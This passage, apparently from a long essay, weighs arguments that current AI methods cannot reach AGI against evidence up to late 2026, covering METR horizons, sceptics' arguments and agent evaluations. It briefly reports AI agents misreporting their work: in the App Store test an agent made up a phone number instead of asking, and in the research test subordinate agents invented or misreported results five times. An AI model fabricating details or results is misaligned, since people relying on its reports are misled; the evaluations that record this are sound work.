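A trend can be useful even when nobody knows why it holds. In January 2026 Cotra extended METR's line and guessed that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. By March she thought that guess was much too low. The November figure, measured on a different set of tasks, was 27 hours, close to her original guess. Without the graph, there would have been no good reason to expect so much progress in ten months.

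Looking several years ahead is much harder, because curves that agree today can diverge later. If both curves discussed above start at 27 hours in November 2026, with a first doubling of 3.6 months, then a year later steady doubling gives about 270 hours and the superexponential curve about 390. METR could not reliably tell these apart if its error bars stayed as wide as they were for Opus 4.6. By November 2029, steady doubling gives a horizon of about 14 working years, while the superexponential curve has already reached infinity. Growth could also slow because developers run out of long tasks with checkable answers to train on, and the data so far can't rule that out either.

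Which of these futures is more likely depends on what drives the trend. If it comes mainly from training on tasks that are easy to check, horizons should grow more slowly where checking is difficult, as they appear to in Naam's office data. If AI is increasingly speeding up its own development, doubling times should keep shrinking even when spending on computing grows no faster. Researchers can look for both patterns now, without waiting for a model to attempt a year of work.

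## Do present methods lack something that AGI needs?

Some sceptics think the trend on METR's graph must eventually slow because today's systems lack an ability that more training of the same kind won't supply. They disagree about which ability it is. Their arguments are more useful than a hunch because each identifies a mechanism and implies that certain results shouldn't happen. By December 2026, plenty of results were available to check them against.

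### Rules and world models

In the late 1990s Gary Marcus trained small neural networks to copy binary numbers, using only even numbers, which all end in zero. When he tested them on an odd number, they copied the other digits but put a zero at the end. A person who understands the rule "repeat what you see" can apply it to any number, but the networks had learned only which outputs went with their training inputs. Marcus has argued ever since that neural networks do well close to their training examples and unpredictably further away, and that more data widens the range in which they do well but doesn't remove the limit.

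Marcus's remedy is to combine neural networks with explicit symbols, an approach known as neurosymbolic AI. Simanaitis (2025) quotes him as saying that Amazon and Google DeepMind were already building such hybrids. Above all, Marcus wants AI systems to have a world model, an explicit record of things and how they are related that the system can consult and update. A simple example is a chess program's list of which piece is on which square.

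If Marcus is right, language models should keep making absurd mistakes however large they get. In 2020 he and Ernest Davis gave GPT-3 a story in which someone absent-mindedly adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice. GPT-3 continued it by having the person drink the mixture and die. Astral Codex Ten's *somewhat contra marcus on ai scaling* replied that people don't have tidy world models either. They have messy habits of thought that, at their best, approximate a world model, and a network might develop something similar in the same way. The New Atlantis' *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over* gives a possible explanation of how, quoting Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, who said that predicting the next word well enough requires understanding the reality that produced it. The article adds that researchers have found a map of the Earth stored in language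 models.

Newer models no longer make GPT-3's mistakes, so the grape juice example no longer counts as evidence. Marcus's doubts about making models bigger have held up better. Lockwood (2026) writes in *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all* that OpenAI released an enormous model in February 2025, which Altman described as "magic", then announced its retirement in April and shut it down in July. Marcus told Hoffmann, in *‘Not on the Best Path’*, that language models had reached a "point of diminishing returns". He was at least partly right about bigger networks trained only to predict more text, but developers were already getting larger gains by training the same kind of network to reason through problems with checkable answers.

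In 2026 Altman said he would bet that "there is another new architecture to find", one that would improve on the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, as much as the transformer improved on its predecessor. In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, Marcus took this as an admission that AGI requires a new architecture. But in the words Marcus quotes, Altman only predicted that a better design exists. He did not rule out that the present one could reach AGI more slowly.

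### The Apple study

In June 2025 researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which quickly became the most famous sceptical experiment. They tested reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, on four puzzles whose difficulty they could set exactly. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of discs between pegs, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With n discs the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so three discs need 7 moves and ten need 1,023. The other puzzles involved jumping checkers, crossing a river and rearranging blocks. The models had to write out every move, and a program checked the list.

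Ordinary models did as well as or better than the reasoning models on the easiest versions. Reasoning helped on harder ones, but past a certain size both kinds of model failed completely. As the reasoning models approached that point, they began to reason less, though they had plenty of their allowance left. Giving them the correct procedure hardly helped. Marcus wrote in *When billion-dollar AIs break down over puzzles a child can do* that the paper had all but destroyed the idea that such models reason reliably.

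In a half-joking reply written with an AI model's help, Alex Lawsen pointed out two faults in the study. Some of the larger river-crossing puzzles had no solution, but the study counted the models as failing them. The longest answers also exceeded the limit of 64,000 tokens (word fragments). At roughly ten tokens per move, the solution for 15 discs takes more than 300,000. When Lawsen asked instead for a short program that would print the moves, models generally wrote a correct one.

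The limit doesn't explain failures at eight or ten discs, where the answer fits easily. A small rate of slips could. If a model gets each move right with probability p, and one slip ruins the answer, then

P(perfect solution) = p^(2ⁿ − 1)

With p at 99.9%, the model solves seven discs 88% of the time, ten discs 36% of the time and twelve discs less than 2% of the time. The apparent sudden loss of reasoning may therefore be a small, constant error rate compounding over a solution that doubles in length with every disc. This doesn't explain everything Apple found, such as the shrinking effort. Nor does it excuse the models, because Marcus's complaint was about reliability, and ordinary software solves this puzzle without error. He did concede that many people fail at eight discs.

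In November 2025 Meyerson and colleagues published *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, in which a system completed the 20-disc tower, over a million moves, without a mistake. The system asked separate copies of a small, cheap model for one move at a time and took a vote on each move. The instructions included the strategy, so the model didn't have to discover it, but the experiment showed that errors needn't accumulate if the surrounding software catches them. By December 2026 a leading agent would normally write a program for the puzzle and run it. Marcus, in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, still claims "vindication" for the Apple paper, which he calls unfairly maligned. The Apple paper is fair evidence of how 2025's models behaved without tools, but it did not establish a limit on what people could build from those models, as Meyerson's system showed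 five months later.

### Learning from the physical world

Yann LeCun argues that the way language models predict text works poorly for other data, such as video. A language model picks its next token from a fixed list of perhaps 100,000, so it can assign a probability to each, but nobody can list every possible next second of a video. Most of what varies between those possibilities, such as how each leaf moves in the wind, is both unpredictable and unimportant. A network trained to predict every pixel averages the possibilities and produces a blur. LeCun therefore wants systems that predict an abstract summary of what happens next and leave out the unpredictable details.

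He also thinks text contains too little information about the world. In talks he has compared a language model's training data with what a child sees. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and he estimates that the optic nerves carry about two million bytes a second:

16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes

That is about six times the 2 × 10¹³ bytes of text he assumed for a large language model. The comparison is rough, since consecutive moments of vision are nearly identical and text carries much more information per byte.

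LeCun's best-known prediction from this argument was wrong. In January 2022 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that if you put an object on a table and push the table, the object moves too. He said that no text explains this, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. ChatGPT came out that November, and people soon showed it answering questions of this kind, so text evidently contains more information about physics than he supposed.

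AI systems can still describe a table more easily than they can clear one, and LeCun's argument remains open for physical work. Others are pursuing similar ideas. Marketplace's *large language models versus world models* (2025) mentions Stanford's Fei-Fei Li and Google's work on world models for robots. Marcus told the programme that world models are the key to AGI, though his are symbolic and LeCun's are learned. How much this matters depends on the definition of AGI. A robot that can't make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen is a serious problem if AGI must do everything people do, but a minor one if it only has to do intellectual work.

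LeCun has a second argument that applies to text as well. Suppose each token has a probability e of taking the answer irrecoverably off course. The chance that an answer of n tokens stays on course is then

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If e, the chance that any given token makes the answer irrecoverably wrong, is one in a thousand, an answer of 10,000 tokens would be correct about once in 22,000 attempts. The algebra is right, but the conclusion depends on the assumption that mistakes are irrecoverable. Reasoning models often detect a mistake and backtrack, and when they do, a longer answer can be more reliable than a short one.

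### Learning on the job

Developers adjust a model's parameters during training and then freeze them. The model can use the text it is given, called its context, but that text does not change the parameters. The model therefore retains nothing from one session to the next unless its new context includes notes from the earlier one. Continuing to train the model is risky because the same parameters support many skills, and adjusting them for new material can damage old abilities. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

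If the argument is right, models will disappoint in jobs where people become good by spending months with the same customers, colleagues and equipment. Two results fit the argument. GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory, and Astra lost everything it had learned in the ARC games once a run ended.

Workarounds have improved, especially the notes and summaries that harnesses keep. Retraining also now takes little computing in some fields. *My Journey Towards Coding Agents* (Dettmers, 2026) describes a way to adapt an openly available model to a company's private code with a couple of days of computing on a graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip used for AI. On that code, the adapted model equalled or beat the model that had generated its training data. A company could repeat this every week, but a human colleague can remember a morning's correction that same afternoon, and few jobs leave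 records as tidy as a codebase. Of the abilities sceptics say are missing, learning on the job is the one most plausibly still missing. It is unsettled whether AGI needs to store what it learns in its parameters or could rely on very good notes kept outside them.

### The amount of data

By the age of 13, a child has heard or read about 100 million words. Developers trained leading models in 2024 on about 15 trillion tokens, roughly 150,000 times as many. People who define intelligence as learning quickly, as Chollet does, consider this need for data the central failure of present methods, and think that training bigger models on more text only hides it.

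Some sceptics predicted that progress would stall when models ran out of text to train on. In *Will scaling work?*, a dialogue between an imaginary sceptic and believer, the sceptic calculates that scaling would need 100,000 times as much data as is available, and doubts that models can make up the difference by generating their own data.

In mathematics and programming, developers can largely train models without new human writing. A model can attempt a problem thousands of times while a checker picks out the correct attempts, and developers then train on those. Sceptics have therefore narrowed their argument to work that is harder to check. *A Bear Case* predicted that this kind of training "will not meaningfully generalize beyond domains with easy verification", and that claim is still unresolved.

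The comparison with a child is also a little misleading, because a model needs huge amounts of data mainly for its initial, general training. After that, it can learn some skills from very little data. Dettmers and his colleague Ethan Shen used 500 examples to make a small model almost as good as the leading ones at finding the right function in a large body of code.

A teenager learns to drive in some dozens of hours, while self-driving companies have needed millions of miles. In the discussion under *At least an equal level of data efficiency*, one participant dismissed the companies' claims of superhuman safety, saying that firms make such claims until the day they shut down. Another pointed to crash data published by Waymo, Google's sister company, and argued that Waymo had automated a good deal of human labour without solving AGI, even if it made the problem easier by restricting where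 the cars go. If the second participant is right, inefficient learning makes each new job expensive to automate, but not impossible. The inefficiency would then matter most for work that is rare, varied or quick to change, where collecting enough data is too expensive.

### The limits of chips

Tim Dettmers, of the Allen Institute for AI, is known for getting large models to run in less memory. His December 2025 essay, *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, begins from the point that computation is physical. A chip has to move data to where it does the arithmetic, and he says the resources needed to do this grow with the square of the distance. Smaller transistors make arithmetic more efficient but help much less with memory. A manufacturer can therefore easily build a chip that does arithmetic faster than its memory can supply the data.

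Dettmers thinks GPU performance relative to price peaked around 2018. Later gains came from one-off improvements, such as faster memory, special circuits for AI's most common calculation, and numbers stored in fewer bits. Going from 16 bits per number to 8 and then to 4 halves the memory needed each time, but two more halvings would leave only a single bit, and he believes accuracy suffers well before that.

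Each equal improvement in quality takes a multiple of the computing used for the one before. While chips were improving exponentially, they roughly offset this growth, so the cost of steady progress rose steadily. Without better chips, the cost grows exponentially. He predicted "maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling left."

Dan Fu of Together AI, which rents out computing for AI, replied within a week. According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), Fu calculated that leading training runs often used only about 20% of the chips' theoretical capacity, and that running a finished model often used less than 10%. He also pointed out that the models available then had been trained on older chips, so the effect of the latest ones hadn't appeared yet.

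The first point is weaker than it looks, because even going from 20% to 100% would be another one-time improvement, multiplying useful computing by five, or 2.3 doublings. The second point was a good reason to expect further progress in 2026, and that progress occurred.

Dettmers's own work provides better evidence against a hardware ceiling. He raised a small model's score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, from 0% to 24%, about level with GPT-4o at the time. He did this without better chips, largely by building software that corrected misremembered function names and supplied missing tags in the model's output. He also takes AI's abilities seriously. PodRocket's *The End of GPU Scaling?*, which covers a debate between him and Fu, sums up his message about agents as "use agents or be left behind."

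Dettmers's deadline runs to the end of 2027, so it is too early to call his forecast wrong. But he also suggested that Google's Gemini might signal a plateau, and METR's measurements since then show the opposite. A larger weakness is that he never estimates how much computing AGI would take, and a limit on computing rules out AGI only if AGI needs more than the limit allows. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* accepts that progress must plateau somewhere, and asks how far it could go first if AI helps to design the chips. Dettmers partly makes up for the missing estimate by requiring AGI to do physical work too, which makes his title easier to defend but less relevant to the claims of OpenAI and Nvidia.

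### A proof that it can't be done

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, made the most ambitious argument of all. They claimed to prove that nobody can feasibly build human-like AI by learning from data, whatever the method.

In this thought experiment, an engineer called Dr Ingenia wants to learn a program from examples of what people do in various situations. The assumptions make the task as easy as possible. The data are perfect, Dr Ingenia can use any learning method, including ones not yet invented, and a suitable program is guaranteed to exist. Dr Ingenia needs only a modest chance of finding a program that does slightly better than guessing.

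In the formal version, each situation s is a string of n ones and zeros. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and Bₛ is the set of behaviours a person might show in situation s. Dr Ingenia must find a program A, no longer than some limit K, for which

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ| / |B| + ε(n)

The fraction is the success rate of a random guess, and ε(n) is the small margin by which A must beat it. The margin may shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than some fixed power of n, such as 1/n². The engineer's chance of finding such a program may also be small, but it too can shrink no faster than some fixed power of n.

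The proof is by contradiction and uses a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. A solver receives labelled examples and a promise that either a short, efficient program predicts every label or no short program does appreciably better than chance. The solver has to say which is true, a task the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had already shown to be intractable. If Dr Ingenia had an efficient learning method, the solver could run it on the examples several times and test the resulting programs on new examples. If any program clearly beat chance, the first case would be true, and otherwise the second. Such a method would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance efficiently, so it cannot exist.

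"Intractable" here means NP-hard, and almost all computer scientists believe, without a proof, that NP-hard problems have no efficient general solution. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that the resources needed grow astronomically as situations become more complex. They say any AI built in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind", or like a substantial part of one, such as language or reasoning.

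Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, traced the flaw to the source of the examples. In the story about Dr Ingenia they come from human behaviour, but the proof allows any source that a computer can sample efficiently, because the examples have to include Hirahara's hard cases. The proof therefore shows that no efficient method can learn everything, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s. It doesn't show that human behaviour can't be learned. Similarly, no known method solves every timetabling problem efficiently, but schools still produce timetables.

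Guerzhoy also shows that the same argument would rule out tasks machines can already do. If "human behaviour" is replaced with "the labels in ImageNet", a large collection of photographs, the same steps lead to the conclusion that no machine can learn those labels, although neural networks learned to label the photographs well in 2012. The argument would even prove that no machine can learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

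Repairing the proof would require defining human behaviour mathematically and showing that it contains the hard cases. The repair would also have to account for inductive biases, the built-in assumptions that make a method good at some kinds of data. The networks that learned ImageNet had a design well suited to natural images, and some design may suit human behaviour. A defender might argue that human behaviour does contain the hard cases, because people can follow any procedure, including scrambling codes that no learner could work out from examples. Guerzhoy replies that people follow such procedures with pen and paper, and that learning may become much easier if the data include the written steps.

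This objection defeats the claim about real systems. The practical conclusions were already hard to reconcile with experience. Van Rooij and colleagues say that AIs produced in practice fail even the low standard of doing slightly better than chance. But a random string of ones and zeros is practically never a sensible reply to a question, so a chatbot that replies sensibly one time in a hundred does far better than chance. They could correctly answer that the theorem is about what happens as situations grow longer without limit, so no result at ordinary lengths refutes it. But then the theorem can't support a prediction about the next few decades either.

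Even a sound proof would apply only to machines that imitate people, not to one that does a company's accounts correctly but in a way no accountant would. Van Rooij and colleagues are right that nobody has shown AGI to be inevitable, and Guerzhoy agrees with them on this point.

### What the new mathematics rules out

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three the next day over a sign error (Retraction Watch, October 2026, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*). Zvi Mowshowitz (October 2026, *New Math from OpenAI*) noted that the model had been given about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so it made progress on roughly 9%. About 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check (Xena Project, November 2026, *...and the proof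 is checked in Lean*). In November AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers that was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

These results are a hard test for theories of what AI can't do. The answers could not have been in the training data, because nobody knew them, and one error can invalidate a long proof.

| Argument | Did it rule out these results? | Reason |
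|---|---|---|
| Models only repeat or reshuffle what they have read | Yes | The proofs were new |
| Errors compound with every token | Yes | Long proofs should almost never be right |
| Reasoning collapses on complex problems (the strong reading of Apple's study) | Yes | The proofs are far more complex than the puzzles |
| Learning human-like reasoning is intractable | Not the theorem itself, though its authors' practical conclusions fit badly | The model needn't reason as people do |
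| Networks generalise unreliably | No | Checking can remove the failures |
| Models need data from the physical world | No | Mathematics needs very little |
| Models can't learn after training | No | Each proof is a separate job |
| Models need too much data | No | Checkable problems supply endless practice |
| Chips have nearly stopped improving | No | The results came within the predicted window |

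The view in the first row was once common. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* recalls that people dismissed early language models as "stochastic parrots" and "autocomplete on steroids". Neither description fits the October model. *A Bear Case* is harder to judge. It doubted that much longer chains of reasoning would lead to mathematics "being solved", which is a higher standard than solving some famous problems, but its forecast certainly leaned too far towards pessimism.

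Results in number theory neither refute nor support the arguments in the lower half of the table, such as those about robots or long-term memory, because those arguments imply nothing about number theory.

The figures give some support only to the argument about reliability. Progress on 9% of problems is remarkable in mathematics, where a checker or an expert can pick out the successes, but it would be useless in a tax office if nobody could tell which 9% to trust. The problems were chosen because they were unsolved, so the rate on routine work would be far higher. Still, the October papers show how much an unreliable reasoner can do with a good filter, not what it can do without one.

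### Is Marcus vindicated?

Marcus wrote his response to Astra a month before those papers. He called its use of symbolic world models "extraordinarily vindicating".

One of the two claims in his argument was that reliable thinking needs explicit symbols. Astra's shorthand notes support this, because they closely resembled what he had recommended and Astra played extremely well with them. The use of proof checkers in mathematics also supports it, because a proof checker is a purely symbolic program.

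The other claim was that neural networks wouldn't develop such symbols just by getting larger, so engineers would have to combine them with a different kind of system. Astra looks more like evidence against this claim. As far as outsiders can tell, a trained network invented the notation and wrote it as text. OpenAI may have added symbolic machinery that it hasn't described, and Marcus complained that scientists knew too little about how the model works. But that uncertainty weakens the case for him as much as the case against him.

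Marcus called the robustness of the new ability "THE key question". A game on a small grid has a few objects and fixed rules, so a short list can describe it completely. It would be more impressive if Astra could keep an accurate model of a warehouse whose stock records are partly wrong, and notice when the records don't match the shelves. Marcus also expected Astra, like other recent models, to perform best where answers can be checked. This wasn't a bold prediction, since the pattern was already visible. The October manuscripts fitted it, though they came from a different OpenAI model.

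Marcus's bet with Miles Brundage is a better test, because its ten tasks were fixed in December 2024 and it runs to the end of 2027. In September Marcus knew of no AI that had succeeded at any of them. gleem's *On Progress Toward AGI*, a discussion on Physics Forums, lists all ten tasks, including following the plot of a new film and knowing when to laugh, writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a non-expert's description, and writing a screenplay good enough for an Oscar.

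Two of the tasks already look much closer than they did. One is to learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours. Astra has done this for the ARC games, which are far simpler than most commercial games. The other is to turn arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check. The October model supplied checkable code with nearly half of its own papers, but a model that can handle its own proofs may still struggle with an old proof that omits many steps.

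## Can AI agents do long, open-ended work?

People will have to judge the screenplay in Marcus's bet, because no computer can mark it. Some other sceptics now prefer tests that need human judgement too. By 2026 leading models were getting top marks on so many benchmarks that a group of researchers, several at Princeton, began giving agents a few long, messy jobs and studying closely how they did them.

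Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that benchmarks can overstate or understate an agent's ability. Practice on similar tasks can raise scores faster than ability, and an agent that could do the job can fail because it gets stuck on a website's test for robots. Researchers who run only one or two tasks can clear such obstacles by hand and spend far more on each attempt. Anthropic, for example, spent about $20,000 having agents write a C compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run.

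A single success is poor evidence of how often an agent would succeed at the same task again. It is also not enough to rank two models, since results may vary more between runs of the same model than between models.

### Publishing an iPhone app

The group's project is called CRUX, short for Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations. In its first test, an agent had to build an iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The researchers kept the app simple because they were more interested in the bureaucracy, which includes security certificates, a privacy policy on a public web page, compliance questionnaires and Apple's reviewers. They ran Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw, a harness for long-running tasks, and gave it a virtual Mac and the accounts it needed.

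The agent took about 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app, publish the privacy policy, fill in the forms and submit everything. Apple approved the app ten days later. People stepped in five times, four of them because of Apple's rules or a software crash. The only avoidable case was when the agent couldn't find login details that the researchers had already given it.

The run cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app accounted for $25, and the agent spent nearly all the rest checking whether Apple had replied. Partway through, unprompted, it found a way to check that cut its running cost from $35 an hour to $3. It also made up a phone number for Apple's form instead of asking for one, and the finished app has a sound switch that does nothing. Apple's reviewers missed both faults. The researchers warned Apple four weeks before publishing, because a spammer could use the same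 method to submit thousands of apps.

*Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, by Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, makes six recommendations based on this test and others like it. The first is to state exactly which ability a test measures. According to the paper's newsletter version, Anthropic's compiler could handle the Linux kernel, the core of a major operating system, but users complained that it failed on "hello world", a very simple program. Admirers were judging whether agents could work productively for days, and critics whether anyone would want to use the result. The paper also recommends that researchers record every human intervention, and analyse and publish the agent's logs. The other recommendations are to monitor the agent while it works, which might have caught the phone number in time, to do dry runs first, and to report the cost.

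### The shadow evaluation

The next test was about research. Earlier attempts to judge AI-written research had mostly relied on anonymous peer review. For example, a system from the Tokyo company Sakana AI had written three papers for a 2025 conference workshop, and one scored high enough for acceptance. But peer review in AI is inconsistent. When NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, had two committees review the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many papers and mention only the one that got in.

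Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used a different method, which they call a shadow evaluation. They chose two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS but not yet made public, so no model could have read the answers. An agent worked independently on each paper's main question. One or more of the paper's human authors, who had spent months on the same question, then graded the result as they would a conference submission.

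One question was how precisely developers can control a chatbot's personality. The other was how to build a detector for when a model that analyses tables starts receiving data unlike its training data. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of credit for using the model, further credit for GPU experiments, and full web access. Its goal was to write a paper good enough for a leading conference.

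The graders rejected both papers, giving the personality paper 2 out of 6 and the detector paper 1 out of 6. David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute, who graded the personality paper, called its methods "bizarre, and hard to understand." Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto objected to the detector paper's conclusion that no useful signal existed, because it was based on a few signals that had failed.

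The agents' engineering was much better than their research. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty GPU set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments. Before the test, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered the question expected the agents to get trapped in a loop of errors they couldn't fix, but this didn't happen. The researchers found no faked results in the final papers. Subordinate agents invented or misreported results five times, and the main agent caught them each time. The graders even thought the agents' initial ideas resembled their own early ones.

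After more than a hundred hours with the logs, the team identified five ways in which the agents went wrong.

- *Poor judgement about what makes publishable research.* The agents tested ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial data, then presented the failures as findings.
- *Uncreative responses to criticism.* AI reviewers identified many of the faults that the human graders later raised, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents mostly replied by adding caveats and narrowing their claims.
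- *Failure to abandon a bad plan.* The detector agent tried six approaches, dropped all of them within 14 hours, and spent the rest of its time arguing that the detector couldn't work.
- *Poor use of time and money.* Both agents left more than half of their model credit unspent. One declared itself finished seven hours early, just after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again.
- *Forgotten instructions.* The personality agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. Both papers broke NeurIPS's nine-page limit, for which the conference would have rejected them unread.

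The team then repeated the detector task with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, to check whether OpenClaw had caused the poor results. The new agent also ran weak experiments and contributed nothing new. It wasted its budget in the opposite way to the first agent, spending all $3,000 in just over two days and leaving nearly 100 hours unused. It did improve on the first agent by finding a dataset that had changed naturally over time, instead of relying on artificial changes.

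### What two rejected papers can prove

Two questions are a very small sample, and both required a good deal of originality. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge both problems, and add that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively, which could have affected the design or their reading of the logs. As safeguards, they included collaborators with different expectations and published the raw material as far as confidentiality allowed. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* also calls for future tests to include, from the start, people who disagree with its authors.

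The study also did not compare the agents with human researchers. NeurIPS rejects most submissions, and a good researcher with six days might also have failed. This objection would be stronger if the agents had run out of time while working on a promising idea, but they gave up on their best ideas on the first day and had resources to spare.

According to 虎嗅网's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a *Nature* report, one expert thought that the harness had too few guardrails and that a stricter one would fix some of the failures. That seems likely for the page limit and the unspent money, since a few lines of code could enforce both. It is less clear how a harness would give an agent the judgement to see that an experiment is too weak to settle anything. The team had already asked a newer model, Claude Fable 5, to improve the harness after pilot runs, and the model made sweeping changes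 based on a single example.

Kapoor told *Nature* that fully automating open-ended research was still a long way off. The experiment can't support that forecast, because it measured agents at one moment, using models that have since been superseded. Anthropic had limited Fable 5's ability to do advanced AI research, so the team couldn't test the company's strongest model even in August, and stronger ones have now come out. When the team's leaders launched STABL in November, they still cited only the first results.

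### Freelance work

In the same announcement, Kapoor and colleagues wrote of a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. The shadow evaluation is evidence of a gap, but showing that it is growing would take measurements from at least two dates.

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on 240 real projects from freelancers on the website Upwork. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit known for warning about extinction risk from AI, built it with the data company Scale AI. The projects cover 23 fields, including architecture, animation, audio production and data analysis, and the median project took a professional 11.5 hours. Each project comes with the client's brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. Human reviewers compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. An agent's score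 is the percentage of projects that pass.

Mazeika and colleagues reported in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025) that the best agent had a pass rate of 2.5%. The July results in the table come from 凤凰网's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese press account of a post by the Center for AI Safety. The November results come from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

| Date | Agent or model | Projects passed |
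|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | about 21% |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | about 21% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

Better models don't explain all of this. By July the testers had added a second agent that inspected the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for correction. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other models. US export controls ended its test after 218 projects, but even counting all the remaining projects as failures, it scored 14.6%, the highest figure at the time.

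The odds of passing rose roughly 27-fold in just over a year, from 1:39 to about 7:10. METR's time horizons, which come mostly from verifiable software tasks, grew about elevenfold over the same period if they doubled every 3.6 months. On the curve METR fits to its results, that would raise the odds of success on a given task between six- and elevenfold. The comparison is rough because the harness and budget changed, and the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports that METR's assumption that longer tasks are harder for AI did not hold on the freelance projects. Still, these figures give no sign that AI performance on work judged by people is falling further behind its performance on verifiable tasks.

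That is hard to reconcile with the "growing chasm". Sceptics can reply that freelance projects aren't fully open-ended, because the client has already decided what to make. A freelancer who animates a logo doesn't have to work out whether the company needs one. This is fair, but it narrows the sceptics' claim considerably. Much paid work has a clear brief and no automatic way to check the result, and agents are getting better at it very quickly. The remaining gap would be in work where someone has to choose the question, recognise a dead end and decide when the answer is good enough.

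Researchers at Epoch AI have looked for that gap in their own work. When one of them tried to hand over his job to AI in February 2026, the AI failed every task. In October, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the standards on average across a set of regular tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, then tested six models, including the two that lead Epoch's overall index of AI capabilities. None reached the standard Epoch expects of an employee. An employee has to finish a research plan, so the unmet standards matter a lot, but eight months earlier AI had produced hardly anything usable.

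### Do agents make people faster?

An agent that can't finish a job alone may still help someone finish it. The best-known evidence against this was an experiment METR published in July 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen programmers listed 246 real tasks on large software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and Claude models from that time.

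The programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a plausible range from 2% to 39%. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Sceptics widely cited the slowdown. The result was sound for early-2025 tools used by people who knew their code extremely well, but it isn't evidence about the agents of late 2026. The programmers' misjudgement of their own speed is still a good reason to distrust surveys in which people estimate their own gains, such as the one in which Anthropic's staff put theirs at about fourfold.

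METR began a larger follow-up in August 2025 and described its problems in *We Are Changing Our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (February 2026). Programmers who returned from the first study now took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less, though both results were compatible with no effect. But many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. These were probably the tasks where AI helped most. Some participants also ran several agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took. METR thought the true gain was probably larger than its figures but couldn't measure it.

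METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids the refusals to work without AI by giving it to everyone. In this pilot, participants were randomly assigned Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and had eight hours of active working time to make a training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The design can't show how much either model helps compared with no AI. The task is also verifiable, since anyone can time a script, so the speed-up may not carry over to deciding which script is worth writing.

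### Could verifiable tasks be enough?

Much of what AI companies want from agents is easy to measure, such as lower training costs, faster models and higher test scores, so they may not need agents that can write a good NeurIPS paper. Agents have already beaten skilled people at speeding up the training of small language models. In March 2026 the researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent adjust a small model's training code in five-minute experiments. Within two days the agent had cut the time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 model, by 11%. In July OpenAI advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later training of a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. If thousands of such gains accumulate, AI research could speed up sharply even while agents remain poor at choosing research questions.

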